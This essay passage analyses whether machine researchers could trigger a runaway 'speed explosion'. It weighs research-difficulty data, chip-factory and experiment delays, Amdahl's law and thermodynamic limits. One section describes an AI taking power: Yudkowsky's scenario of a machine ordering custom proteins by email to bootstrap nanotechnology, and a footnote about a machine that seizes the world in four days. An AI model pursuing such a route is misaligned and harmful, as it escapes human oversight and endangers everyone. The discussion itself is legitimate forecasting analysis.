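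Kitchen guessed that intelligent machines would speed up progress but leave the time between doublings roughly constant, apart from lulls and bursts. For that to happen, the research needed for a doubling would have to double every time the researchers' speed did, which would be a coincidence. Kitchen had good reasons to doubt that every doubling would take two subjective years of research, but those reasons do not show that the amount needed grows at exactly that rate.

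### Yudkowsky and Kurzweil on rising difficulty

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recalls raising a similar question with Kurzweil in 2001. Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same trend line. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers past the point where minds with a billion times as much computing power existed. Kurzweil answered that such minds would keep Moore's law going. He seemed to suggest that further doublings might become harder at the same rate as the machines became better at solving problems. Yudkowsky stressed that Kurzweil was answering on the spot, but he saw no reason why the two rates should match.

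In his view, Moore's law describes how quickly engineers work through a sequence of problems, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. By 2013 he no longer insisted on the exact series. He made the weaker claim that research would go substantially faster if researchers could use its results to speed up their own thinking. He imagined minds a million times as fast as ours, which would live through the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He found it hard to believe that they would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of computers.

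Yudkowsky also imagined an opponent who argues that it is safer to extend the trend, because anyone can count transistors but nobody can measure "difficulty" or "knowledge". He responded by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a statistical regularity may break down when the conditions that produced it change. Replacing human engineers with much faster ones would be such a change.

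He also argued from history that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers had made less than exponential progress. Difficulty could still jump just as machines took over, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

Kitchen's point about the workforce complicates this. A constant number of engineers would indeed have made less than exponential progress as difficulty steadily rose, but a growing number can keep progress exponential while each doubling gets harder. We therefore cannot tell how fast difficulty rose from the record of computing power alone, and also need to know how much research went into each doubling.

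### How much rising difficulty a runaway can survive

Let *g*, the effort ratio, be the number of times more research each doubling takes than the one before. The first doubling takes two years. The second takes 2*g* subjective years, but the researchers now run twice as fast, so it takes *g* calendar years. The third takes 2*g*² subjective years at four times the original speed, or *g*²/2 calendar years. Each wait is *g*/2 times as long as the previous one, and if *g* is below 2 they add up to

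2/(1 − g/2) years

If *g* = 1, the waits add up to Yudkowsky's four years. If *g* is 2 or more, they never get shorter, so their sum grows without limit.

| Effort ratio, g | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.15 | 4.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 20 years | Never |
| 2.5 | 67 years | Never |

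Kitchen's constant doubling time corresponds to *g* = 2. Hanson asked for a more detailed argument that computing power would double every two subjective years, but a speed explosion requires less than that. The research needed per doubling can rise, as long as it less than doubles each time.

Moravec's formulas fit the same scale. If computing power is proportional to knowledge (*V* = *W*), doubling the power requires doubling the knowledge, so each doubling takes twice as much new knowledge as the last and *g* is 2. With *V* = *W*², *g* is about 1.41. Any exponent above 1 makes *g* less than 2, so the boundary Moravec was looking for between the two formulas is at *V* = *W* itself.

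The difficulty exponent β expresses the same idea for continuous growth. Research difficulty is proportional to the level of technology raised to the power β, so the effort ratio *g* equals 2^β. A *g* of 1.15 corresponds to a β of 0.2, and the threshold of 2 corresponds to a β of 1.

Rising difficulty also changes Solomonoff's population explosion, in which a fixed budget buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. His first equation stays the same, and the second gains a term for difficulty:

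dc/dt = Rx

d ln x/dt = Ac^λ x^(−β)

As before, *c* is the size of the research community, *x* is computing power per dollar, *R* is the rate of spending, and λ measures how well research divides among many researchers. Dividing one equation by the other removes time:

Ac^λ dc = Rx^β dx

When both sides are added up from the start, the left side grows like *c*^(1+λ) and the right side like *x*^(1+β). In the long run, *x* and the rate at which the community grows are therefore both proportional to *c* raised to the power (1+λ)/(1+β). The community reaches infinity at a definite date only if that power is above 1, which requires λ to exceed β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential.

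A population explosion is thus easier to stop than a speed explosion, which occurs whenever β is below 1. For example, if β is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, then in the equations a fixed group of researchers who keep getting faster reaches infinite speed, but a growing group working at constant speed never reaches infinite size.

### The research behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling of chip density described by Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

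In the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists measured output by the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. For input, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Companies like IBM also do other research, so the economists used patents to estimate the share that concerned semiconductors. They then divided the spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of researchers it could have hired. This adjusts roughly for talent, since less able researchers earn less and so count for less. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold by 2014, while the doubling time stayed about the same.

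An 18-fold rise spread evenly over the 21.5 doublings in those 43 years makes each doubling about 14% harder than the last. The economists get nearly the same figure from research productivity, which fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, or a *g* of about 1.15. On this estimate, rising difficulty moves the end of Yudkowsky's series from 4 years to about 4.7 but does not prevent the speed explosion.

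The economists also tried other ways of counting the research. The next table shows what several of them imply for the series.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | g | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure, based on semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 1.10 | 4.5 years |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 1.14 | 4.7 years |
| Broad measure, counting conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 1.16 | 4.8 years |
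| Intel alone | 347-fold | 1.31 | 5.8 years |
| Needed to prevent a speed explosion | 3-million-fold | 2 | Never |

The figure for Intel mostly reflects the growth of one company, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The main estimate also changed a lot as the work progressed. Bloom and colleagues' January 2017 draft gives a rise of more than 75-fold, which would put *g* at about 1.2. Even the highest of these figures is far below three million. Carl Shulman made much the same point to Yudkowsky, observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

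Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commented on an early version of the paper, which found that doubling chip density takes 25 times as many researchers as it once did. The writer was not surprised, since chips were already 32 million times as dense. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become vastly more productive. But doublings are the right unit for a speed explosion, because a researcher who doubles in speed does twice as much work per year as before, whatever the starting speed.

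Computing is an unusually favorable case. For productivity in the US economy as a whole, the economists estimate a β of 3.4, which would make each doubling more than ten times as hard as the last. Chip research needed so many more people because the industry expanded it so quickly, which the economists attribute to demand for better chips. Thorstad's examples from drugs and agriculture show that research often gets harder, but they are therefore a poor guide to how much harder it gets for computers.

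These estimates assume that research divides perfectly among researchers (λ = 1). If it doesn't, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the research done, so the problems must have become harder by less than estimated. With λ = 3/4, research productivity in the working paper falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. That lowers β to about 0.15 and brings the end of the speed series forward to about 4.5 years.

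The historical figures put the ratio of β to λ at about 0.2, whatever λ is. A population explosion requires only that this ratio be below 1, so the figures also satisfy that condition, provided that machines divide work about as well as people have. With Solomonoff's middle budget (*R* = 0.1), the infinity point comes after 14.6 years instead of 11 if λ is 1 and β is 0.2, and after 23 years instead of 18 if λ is 1/2 and β is 0.1.

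All these dates are counted from when the machine researchers can do as much research as the entire industry. If they started with a tenth of that capacity and worked alone, their first doubling would take 20 years and the whole series would take 47.

### What the estimate leaves out

The economists counted the industry's spending on research, including research by equipment makers, but not what chipmakers paid for factories and the machines in them. If each generation of chips needs a more expensive factory, researchers who think faster still need the money and time to build it. The research spending also includes laboratory equipment, which the economists converted into the number of people the same money could have hired. But a researcher who starts to think twice as fast does not automatically get twice as much equipment.

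The estimate also omits research outside the industry. Bloom and colleagues mention that a discovery in another branch of materials science might improve computer chips. They considered this harmless to their conclusion that chip research had become less productive, since outside help would make it look more productive. The omission matters more for the threshold, because if outside research grew faster than the industry's own, the total effort behind each doubling rose by more than estimated, and *g* is higher.

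The estimate includes the growth in the workforce that Kitchen pointed out, but not the full benefit of better tools. It counts the dollars firms spent on computers for research, and a dollar bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971. Machine researchers might lose much of this benefit. When computers double in speed, a human engineer waits half as long for a simulation to finish. A machine engineer running on the new hardware also thinks twice as fast, so the simulation takes as much subjective time as before.

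Suppose better tools made human engineers 20% more productive with each doubling of computing speed. For researchers who no longer gain in this way, each doubling would take 1.15 × 1.2, or 1.38, times as much work as the last, and the series would add up to about six and a half years. For *g* to reach 2, tools would need to have made engineers about 75% more productive with every doubling, or roughly 165,000 times as productive between 1971 and 2014. That is not absurd for some tasks. By 2013 the largest of Intel's Core i7 processors had over two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky noted that people could no longer design such chips without computers. But the gain would have to apply to the whole job, including coming up with ideas. Kitchen's objection probably adds years to the series but is unlikely by itself to prevent convergence.

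A 43-year average can also hide changes in the trend. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to keep up with the pace the industry expected, while the underlying problems became harder at an irregular rate. In that case *g* may have been well above 1.15 in some periods and below it in others, and its value for machine researchers could differ from the average.

### More transistors, but not faster steps

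The estimates so far concern the number of transistors on a chip. A speed explosion needs researchers who think faster, and the link between transistor count and speed has weakened. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the trend for serial speed, the number of consecutive steps a processor can carry out per second, had broken down in 2004. Transistor density had continued to rise, but manufacturers used the additional transistors mainly to do more things at once. Leitl had expected something like this in 1996, when he told the extropians list that the next jump in computing would come once massively parallel machines became mainstream.

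The chips that run today's AI are an extreme case. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. This suits AI because most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can calculate many entries of the result in parallel.

Parallel hardware can still make a single mind faster, up to a point. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a calculation through all the model's layers. Many processors can share the arithmetic within a layer and finish it sooner, but each layer can start only after the previous one finishes, and the model can't start a token until it has produced the one before.

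Memory causes another delay. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If a chip serves only a few users at a time, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared the growth of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth in 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. The maximum rate of 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, arithmetic speed grows nearly 130-fold at these rates, but bandwidth only about eightfold. Leitl had complained about the same imbalance in 1996.

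Estimates of the arithmetic trend vary. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years for GPUs, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, and an improvement of about 30% a year in performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues say such estimates are lower partly because they include seldom-used chips, and partly because the circuits that NVIDIA added for AI are counted separately. Those circuits and direct support for 16-bit arithmetic raised performance about tenfold, a gain that designers cannot repeat in the same way.

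The speed explosion would be slower if a researcher's thinking speed rose only as fast as memory bandwidth. On the trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, each doubling of arithmetic speed would then make the researcher about 34% faster instead of twice as fast. With a *g* of 1.15, each generation would still take less time than the last, but together they would take about 14 years instead of 4.7. If thinking speed did not rise at all, every doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

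The researchers could use the remaining arithmetic capacity to run more copies of themselves, but this brings the total back to 4.7 years only if λ is 1. So the more hardware progress depends on parallelism, the more the forecast depends on how well research can be divided among copies.

Buyers have also increased computing power by purchasing more chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost has grown 1.9-fold a year and their power needs have doubled each year. Performance per dollar therefore improved by only about 30% a year, and higher spending accounts for most of the growth. A larger machine can run many more AI researchers, but it speeds up each one only to the extent that its work can be split across more chips. Solomonoff assumed a constant budget, so while spending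 keeps nearly doubling every year, a population explosion would arrive sooner than in his equations.

### How fast a model can write

A company that runs a language model can spread it over more chips and serve fewer users at once, so that each gets answers faster, or it can serve many users more slowly and cheaply. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) includes a simplified calculation in which the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. In real systems, according to the paper, the cost of speed can vary much more widely.

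The time it takes to send data between chips limits how fast a model can run, however many chips it uses. The paper's calculation of maximum speeds on NVIDIA's H100 chips assumes that each hop between chips takes a microsecond. Suppose a model has 100 layers and its chips must exchange results four times in every layer. Even if each exchange needs only one hop, the exchanges take 400 microseconds per token, which limits the model to 2,500 tokens per second. Doubling each chip's arithmetic speed would not raise this limit, but faster connections would, as would a model with fewer layers or fewer exchanges per layer.

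A person speaks at about three tokens per second, so a model at this limit would produce text roughly 750 times as fast as someone talking. It would not be 750 times as fast at research, because it might have to write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an experienced engineer sees immediately.

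## Factories and experiments that do not speed up

A machine engineer that thinks hundreds of times as fast as a person still has to wait for somebody to make the chips it designs. The series ends after four years only if every part of the work speeds up with the engineers. If even one step takes a fixed amount of calendar time, the series has no end date.

Suppose that the first doubling takes 18 months of research and six months in a factory. The engineers then think twice as fast and finish the next 18 months of research in nine, but the factory still takes six. The second doubling therefore takes 15 months, the third 10.5 and the fourth about eight. All the research adds up to three years, however many doublings there are, while the factory adds another six months every time. Ten doublings take

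3 + 10 × 1/2 = 8 years

At the old pace they would take 20 years, and without the delay they would take about four. Speed eventually doubles every six months, which is still exponential growth, but four times as fast as before.

Any fixed delay, however short, prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time. If the factory needed one day per generation, at most 365 generations could fit into a year, so the number completed by any given date would be finite. But speed would still rise a thousandfold in just over four years, and would soon be doubling almost every day until it reached physical limits, so the length of the delay matters much more than whether there is one.

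A six-month delay also slows progress more than the historical rise in the difficulty of chip research does. If each doubling takes 15% more research than the last, ten doublings take about 8.5 years instead of 8.

### Amdahl's law

The fourfold limit is an example of Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that only computers with many processors could bring large advances. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", or managing data, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought special-purpose systems might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. If a fifth of the work is still sequential, even unlimited processors can make the whole job at most five times as fast. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

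His paper contains no equations, but the usual formula is short. If a fraction *f* of the time cannot shrink and the rest of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

In the factory example, *f* is 1/4. Engineers who think ten times as fast complete a generation 3.1 times as fast, in just under eight months. A further hundredfold increase in their thinking speed shortens this by less than two months, to just over six.

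Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In a note printed with Amdahl's paper in 2007, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential share can become negligible on larger problems. Machine engineers might benefit from the same effect. At a thousand times human speed, they have 500 subjective years to think during each six months of manufacturing. If they could use that time to design a chip several generations ahead, each round of manufacturing would more than double their speed. Their speed would still be finite at every date, but its growth would no longer settle at one doubling every six months. Whether they can skip generations depends on how much they can learn only by building the previous one.

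### How long chips take to make

C.C. Wei, who runs the contract chipmaker TSMC, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and raising output now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". According to remarks by Wei quoted in SemiWiki, building a factory takes two to three of those years and raising its output takes another one to two.

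A chip factory can take more than a year to reach volume production after its building is finished. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reported in April that construction of its second Arizona factory was complete, but that volume production would begin only in the second half of 2027. By October the company was installing equipment and had moved the start to the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会* (2026), a report on that month's earnings call. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way and planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Spending on that scale can pay for many factories at once, but each one still takes years to complete.

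The chips also need designing. According to SemiWiki, TSMC has said that it now starts working with customers at least two to three years in advance. Much of this is intellectual work that faster engineers could shorten, but processing the silicon wafers involves a long sequence of physical steps. For the 2-nanometer generation, processing typically takes about 120 days (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, aims to reduce this to 50 days, and to 15 for urgent orders.

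Factories depend in turn on the makers of their equipment, including the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, warned in January that a shortage of equipment might soon limit chipmakers. TSMC said in July that it did not expect such a shortage, because it plans its purchases with suppliers well ahead. Chipmakers can also take years to start using a new kind of machine in production after it exists. TSMC intends to adopt the latest lithography machines, called High-NA, in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough.

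Chipmakers shorten the wait between generations by working on several at once. Each generation takes five to seven years to develop, but TSMC's 2-nanometer process entered volume production at the end of 2025 and its next full generation, A14, should follow about three years later, in 2028. This overlap would help a speed explosion less than it helps TSMC, because engineers who start on a generation before the previous one is ready have to do that work at their old speed.

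Each new generation may also bring only a small gain in speed. TSMC expects A14 to run 10–15% faster than the 2-nanometer process at the same power. At that rate, doubling speed through better transistors alone would take five to seven generations, each with its own delay. Better chip designs can add to this gain, and making a new design on an existing process takes only the time to produce the wafers, since it doesn't require a new factory.

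The next table shows how much a fixed delay would slow the speed explosion if the first doubling took two years in total and each doubling could start only after the previous one finished.

| Part of each cycle that never shrinks | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings | Greatest possible gain in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | No limit |
| 15 days | 4.3 years | 4.7 years | 49 times |
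| 120 days | 6.6 years | 9.9 years | 6 times |
| 6 months | 8 years | 13 years | 4 times |
| 1 year | 12 years | 22 years | 2 times |
| 18 months | 16 years | 31 years | 1.3 times |

If wafer processing were the only fixed delay, progress could still become very fast, especially at the speed Rapidus promises for urgent orders. But if each doubling required a new factory that took three years to build, and construction could not start until the previous factory's chips were in use, each doubling would take longer than the old two years, however fast the engineers thought. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many improvements need new factories and whether machines can build those factories faster than people do.

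### Laboratories that close at night

Engineers also have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky followed this objection through several arguments and replies in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Instruments and robotic hands have improved more slowly than computers. If those trends continued, researchers running on ever faster hardware would soon spend most of their time waiting for clumsy hands to carry out experiments.

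Particle physicists already wait for accelerators, and astronomers compete for time on expensive telescopes. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling astronomers' thinking speed would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He put theoretical mathematics at the other extreme, as a field limited almost entirely by how fast people think.

He thought most research was closer to mathematics in this respect, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments limited the work, laboratories would keep them running while the researchers slept, as observatories and accelerators do. Instruments may also be slow partly because there has been little reason to make them faster. As long as the speed of human thought limits research, a faster robotic hand is of little use. Once instruments became the limit, investors would fund improvements to them.

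The closed laboratories are good evidence about researchers at human speed, but weak evidence about researchers who think a thousand times as fast. A laboratory that is open eight hours a day can do at most three times as much work by staying open 24 hours a day. After that, like an observatory, it needs more or faster instruments. Chip factories already run around the clock, so they can't increase output by extending their hours.

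Yudkowsky himself saw a difficulty with the reply about investment, which is that building better instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program. He thought this delay might slow an intelligence explosion, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

He answered that a fast mind might need very little equipment to begin with. He imagined a machine that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver custom proteins within days, and uses those proteins to build molecular machines. This is a route to molecular nanotechnology, the construction of devices atom by atom, which Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) had made widely known. Very small machines can work very quickly, because an arm a millionth as long, with its tip moving at the same speed, completes a stroke in a millionth of the time. Experiments on that scale could be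 fast, but only after somebody had built the first machines with slower tools.

Part of this scenario has since come true. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could. Molecular nanotechnology did not follow soon afterward, although Yudkowsky had thought it likely would. Building working machines from proteins turned out to require much more than predicting how natural ones fold. AlphaFold does show that computation can replace many experiments, though it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining.

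Yudkowsky also preferred to picture a fast machine as a whole civilization locked in a box with a slow Internet connection, and objected to picturing it as a lone spirit trapped in a statue. The civilization would draw every possible inference from its data and look for the quickest way to get faster tools, but the wait might be very long in subjective time. In a footnote, a machine that has taken over the world in four days complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive, which implies that it thinks nearly two million times as fast as a person.

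### Kelly against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had criticized this kind of scenario five years earlier. His *Thinkism* (2008) quotes a version in which an AI solves protein folding within hours and receives the parts for a nanodevice by FedEx two days later. He thought the scenario was based on confusing intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that anyone can solve a problem by thinking about it well enough.

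In his view, no intelligence could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing scientific literature, because it does not contain enough of the right data. Researchers would have to run many experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations can run much faster than the things they represent, but researchers have to check them against real cells or atoms, which do not speed up.

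Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and expected it to ask questions that no human would, but he denied that discoveries would arrive within a day, or even a year, of the first machine smarter than people. This is a strong objection to any argument for a speed explosion that assumes researchers could solve anything if they had unlimited time to think. If two theories fit every observation so far, researchers cannot find out which is true just by thinking, even for a thousand subjective years.

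His claim about the collider goes too far, because scientists sometimes learn new things from old data. When Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. He needed those measurements, but no new ones. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses this example to argue that careful thinkers had good reason to accept the theory before the eclipse observations of 1919.

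The supplement concedes Kelly's main point, using an everyday example of Amdahl's law. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast reduces the trip to 72 minutes, most of it spent in the store. But researchers, unlike shoppers, can often use extra thought to reduce the time they spend on experiments. They may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests in parallel. They may combine several experiments into one whose results are harder to untangle, or skip the test by building a device that works whichever of their ten best guesses is right.

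Engineers already plan more carefully and try to learn more from each test when tests are expensive. Programmers can test a change easily, so they try things constantly, while space probe designers spend years getting everything right and pack in as many instruments as they can. The supplement also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because improved methods let it map most of the genome in its last two years. People found a way around the bottleneck, but the project still took 13 years, partly because the better methods had to be developed first.

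The remaining wait would have to be estimated separately for each technology, and few people have tried. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how long particular inventions would take even with plenty of capable AI. The only public example Epoch AI could think of that considers both is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labor could double in weeks. If chip factories could multiply nearly as fast, today's construction times would be a poor guide, but making chips requires far more specialized equipment than making solar panels.

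### Fewer experiments, or only a longer wait

A machine that is only faster would run the same experiments as a human engineer, and the wait would seem longer to it. At a thousand times human speed, the 120 days that a wafer takes would last nearly 330 subjective years. Waiting also affects the argument from intelligence, but a smarter machine might need fewer wafers to reach the same result.

Suppose engineers need to find which of a thousand temperature settings is the point where a manufacturing step starts to fail, and each test takes a day. Trying the settings in order takes about 500 days on average. Repeatedly testing the middle of the range that still contains the answer takes ten days. Thinking faster does not shorten either search by much, but choosing the better method saves more than a year. Any competent engineer already knows this method, so a smarter designer's advantage would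 come from finding equally large savings that people have missed, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

Chalmers's machines, each twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, need 49 generations for a hundredfold gain in intelligence. Suppose the first generation takes 18 months of research and six months of experiments, and the research time halves with each generation. If the experiments never get shorter, the hundredfold gain takes 27.5 years, of which 24.5 are spent on experiments. If each 10% gain in intelligence lets the designers learn as much from less experimenting, dividing the experiment time by 1.1, it takes about 8.4 years. The experiments then total at most 5.5 years, even over infinitely many generations, so the whole process again fits into a finite time.

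That improvement could not continue forever, because some tests would always take a minimum amount of time. If that minimum were a week per generation, there would again be no finite date. But an intelligence explosion needs only enough generations to go far beyond human ability, and the hundredfold gain would arrive just six weeks later.

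## Physical limits on speed and on intelligence

No computer can run infinitely fast, so a speed explosion must eventually stop. Chalmers noted that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out endless doublings of speed, and that finite energy would rule them out even under classical physics. The argument for a speed explosion depends on how far above human speed the limit lies.

### How far a signal has to travel

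The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 meters per second, and light travels about three million times as fast. A nerve signal at that speed crosses a brain 15 centimeters wide in 1.5 milliseconds, while light covers the same distance in half a nanosecond. If a machine of the same size needs as many trips across itself per thought as a brain does, it can think at most about three million times as fast. This estimate may be too low because many of the brain's fibers are much slower than 100 meters per second, or too high because electronic signals are slower than light.

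For a machine of any size, the greatest possible speedup is

(*c*/*v*) × (width of the brain / width of the machine)

where *c* is the speed of light and *v* the speed of a nerve signal. A machine 1.5 centimeters wide could be 30 million times as fast as a brain, while one that filled a hall 300 meters long could be only 1,500 times as fast. To go further, designers would have to shrink the machine or arrange its work so that fewer signals need to cross it.

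Shrinking a machine makes it harder to cool. Halving its dimensions leaves a quarter of the surface for heat to escape through. If the smaller machine also runs twice as fast and is no more efficient, every square centimeter must release eight times as much heat.

### The heat of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

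kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At 25 °C, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that reached this minimum could erase 7 × 10²¹ bits per second on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. A colder computer would have a lower minimum, but on Earth its refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

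Yudkowsky compared the brain with this limit in *True Sources of Disagreement*, a December 2008 blog post. He estimated that each synaptic operation, in which one neuron passes a signal to the next, releases about a million times the minimum heat for a one-bit operation. He concluded that a brain could in principle run a million times as fast on the same 20 watts, without any exotic kind of computing, if each operation released a millionth of the heat.

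The estimate is plausible if a synaptic operation counts as one bit. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, about seven million times Landauer's minimum. By late 2021 Yudkowsky put the ratio at about half a million, and attributed it to the thousands of ions that a neuron has to pump back across its membrane after every spike.

Jacob Cannell, a critic of Yudkowsky's views on AI, objected that a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, which takes far more energy than a one-bit operation, and that sending signals along the wiring takes more still. Erasing a bit quickly and reliably also takes about fifty times as much energy as Landauer's minimum, which by itself would reduce the gap from seven million to about 120,000. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to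 Cannell, defends the larger gap. Others have pointed out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy in principle, so the heat from wiring reflects the limits of engineering. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a fast machine would have to compute the way a brain does.

*How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, in Neuroscience News, reports a recent study by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who estimate that the brain uses only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum energy. In their model, the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. At 20 watts, each operation would use about 1,100 times the minimum for erasing one bit, so the 1.26 figure holds only if each operation counts as erasing about 850 bits. Even if the brain does erase that much, a machine might think equally well while erasing less.

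Ma and Guo estimate that current AI chips use about a billion times as much energy as Landauer's minimum. Closing that gap would take about 30 doublings of energy efficiency.

Present hardware could not run a brain anywhere near a million times as fast. NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations per second, which the Frontier supercomputer achieves on 20 megawatts. At Frontier's efficiency, a millionfold speedup would take 20 terawatts, roughly the rate at which humanity uses energy. Hutter cites lower estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would reduce the power needed to 20 to 200 gigawatts, still the output of many large power stations.

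But Landauer's principle limits the computation done per watt, and a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts. A machine as efficient as the brain could run a million times as fast on the 20 megawatts used by the Frontier supercomputer. No known cooling system could remove that much heat from a volume the size of a brain, and if the machine were spread over a large hall, signals would take longer to cross it.

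### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing would avoid Landauer's minimum heat release. In the 1950s John von Neumann supposed that every logical operation must release that much heat. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that Landauer found this applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

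In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only operations that lose no information. For example, a gate with three inputs can pass the first two through unchanged and flip the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, and the outputs still determine all three inputs.

A reversible computer keeps the intermediate results that an ordinary machine would erase. According to Scientific American, the computer copies out the answer and then runs in reverse until it returns to its starting state. In an ideal machine, the energy drawn from a battery for each operation would return to the battery afterward.

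A real reversible computer would still release heat when it corrected errors, because it has to discard the information about what went wrong. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert stresses that logical and thermodynamic reversibility differ. A circuit can preserve all its information and still waste energy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) describes reversible computing as an extremely advanced form of high-precision engineering that people are "still struggling to figure out".

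Even if engineers succeed, reversible circuits may suit a large population of slow researchers better than a few very fast ones, because the circuits generally waste less energy per operation when they switch more slowly.

### The ultimate limits

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast anything can change, whether or not it releases heat. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed that a mass *m* can process at most *mc*²/*h* bits per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. This gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the quantum relation between energy and time.

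A firmer result came from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). A physical system computes by passing from one state to another that differs clearly from it. If its average energy is *E* above the lowest possible level, each such change takes at least

h/(4E)

Earlier researchers had derived a similar limit from the spread of the system's energy. But the spread can be arbitrarily large even when the average energy is fixed, so their result did not rule out that a system with little energy could change arbitrarily fast.

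The shortest time applies to a system that alternates between two states. Over a long sequence of different states, the maximum rate is half as high, at 2*E*/*h*. Each additional joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10³³ more operations per second.

A device that switches twice as fast has to contain at least twice as much energy, so with a finite amount of energy, the series of speed doublings cannot be infinite. The same limit rules out a Zeno machine, an imaginary computer that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time by taking half as long over each step as over the last.

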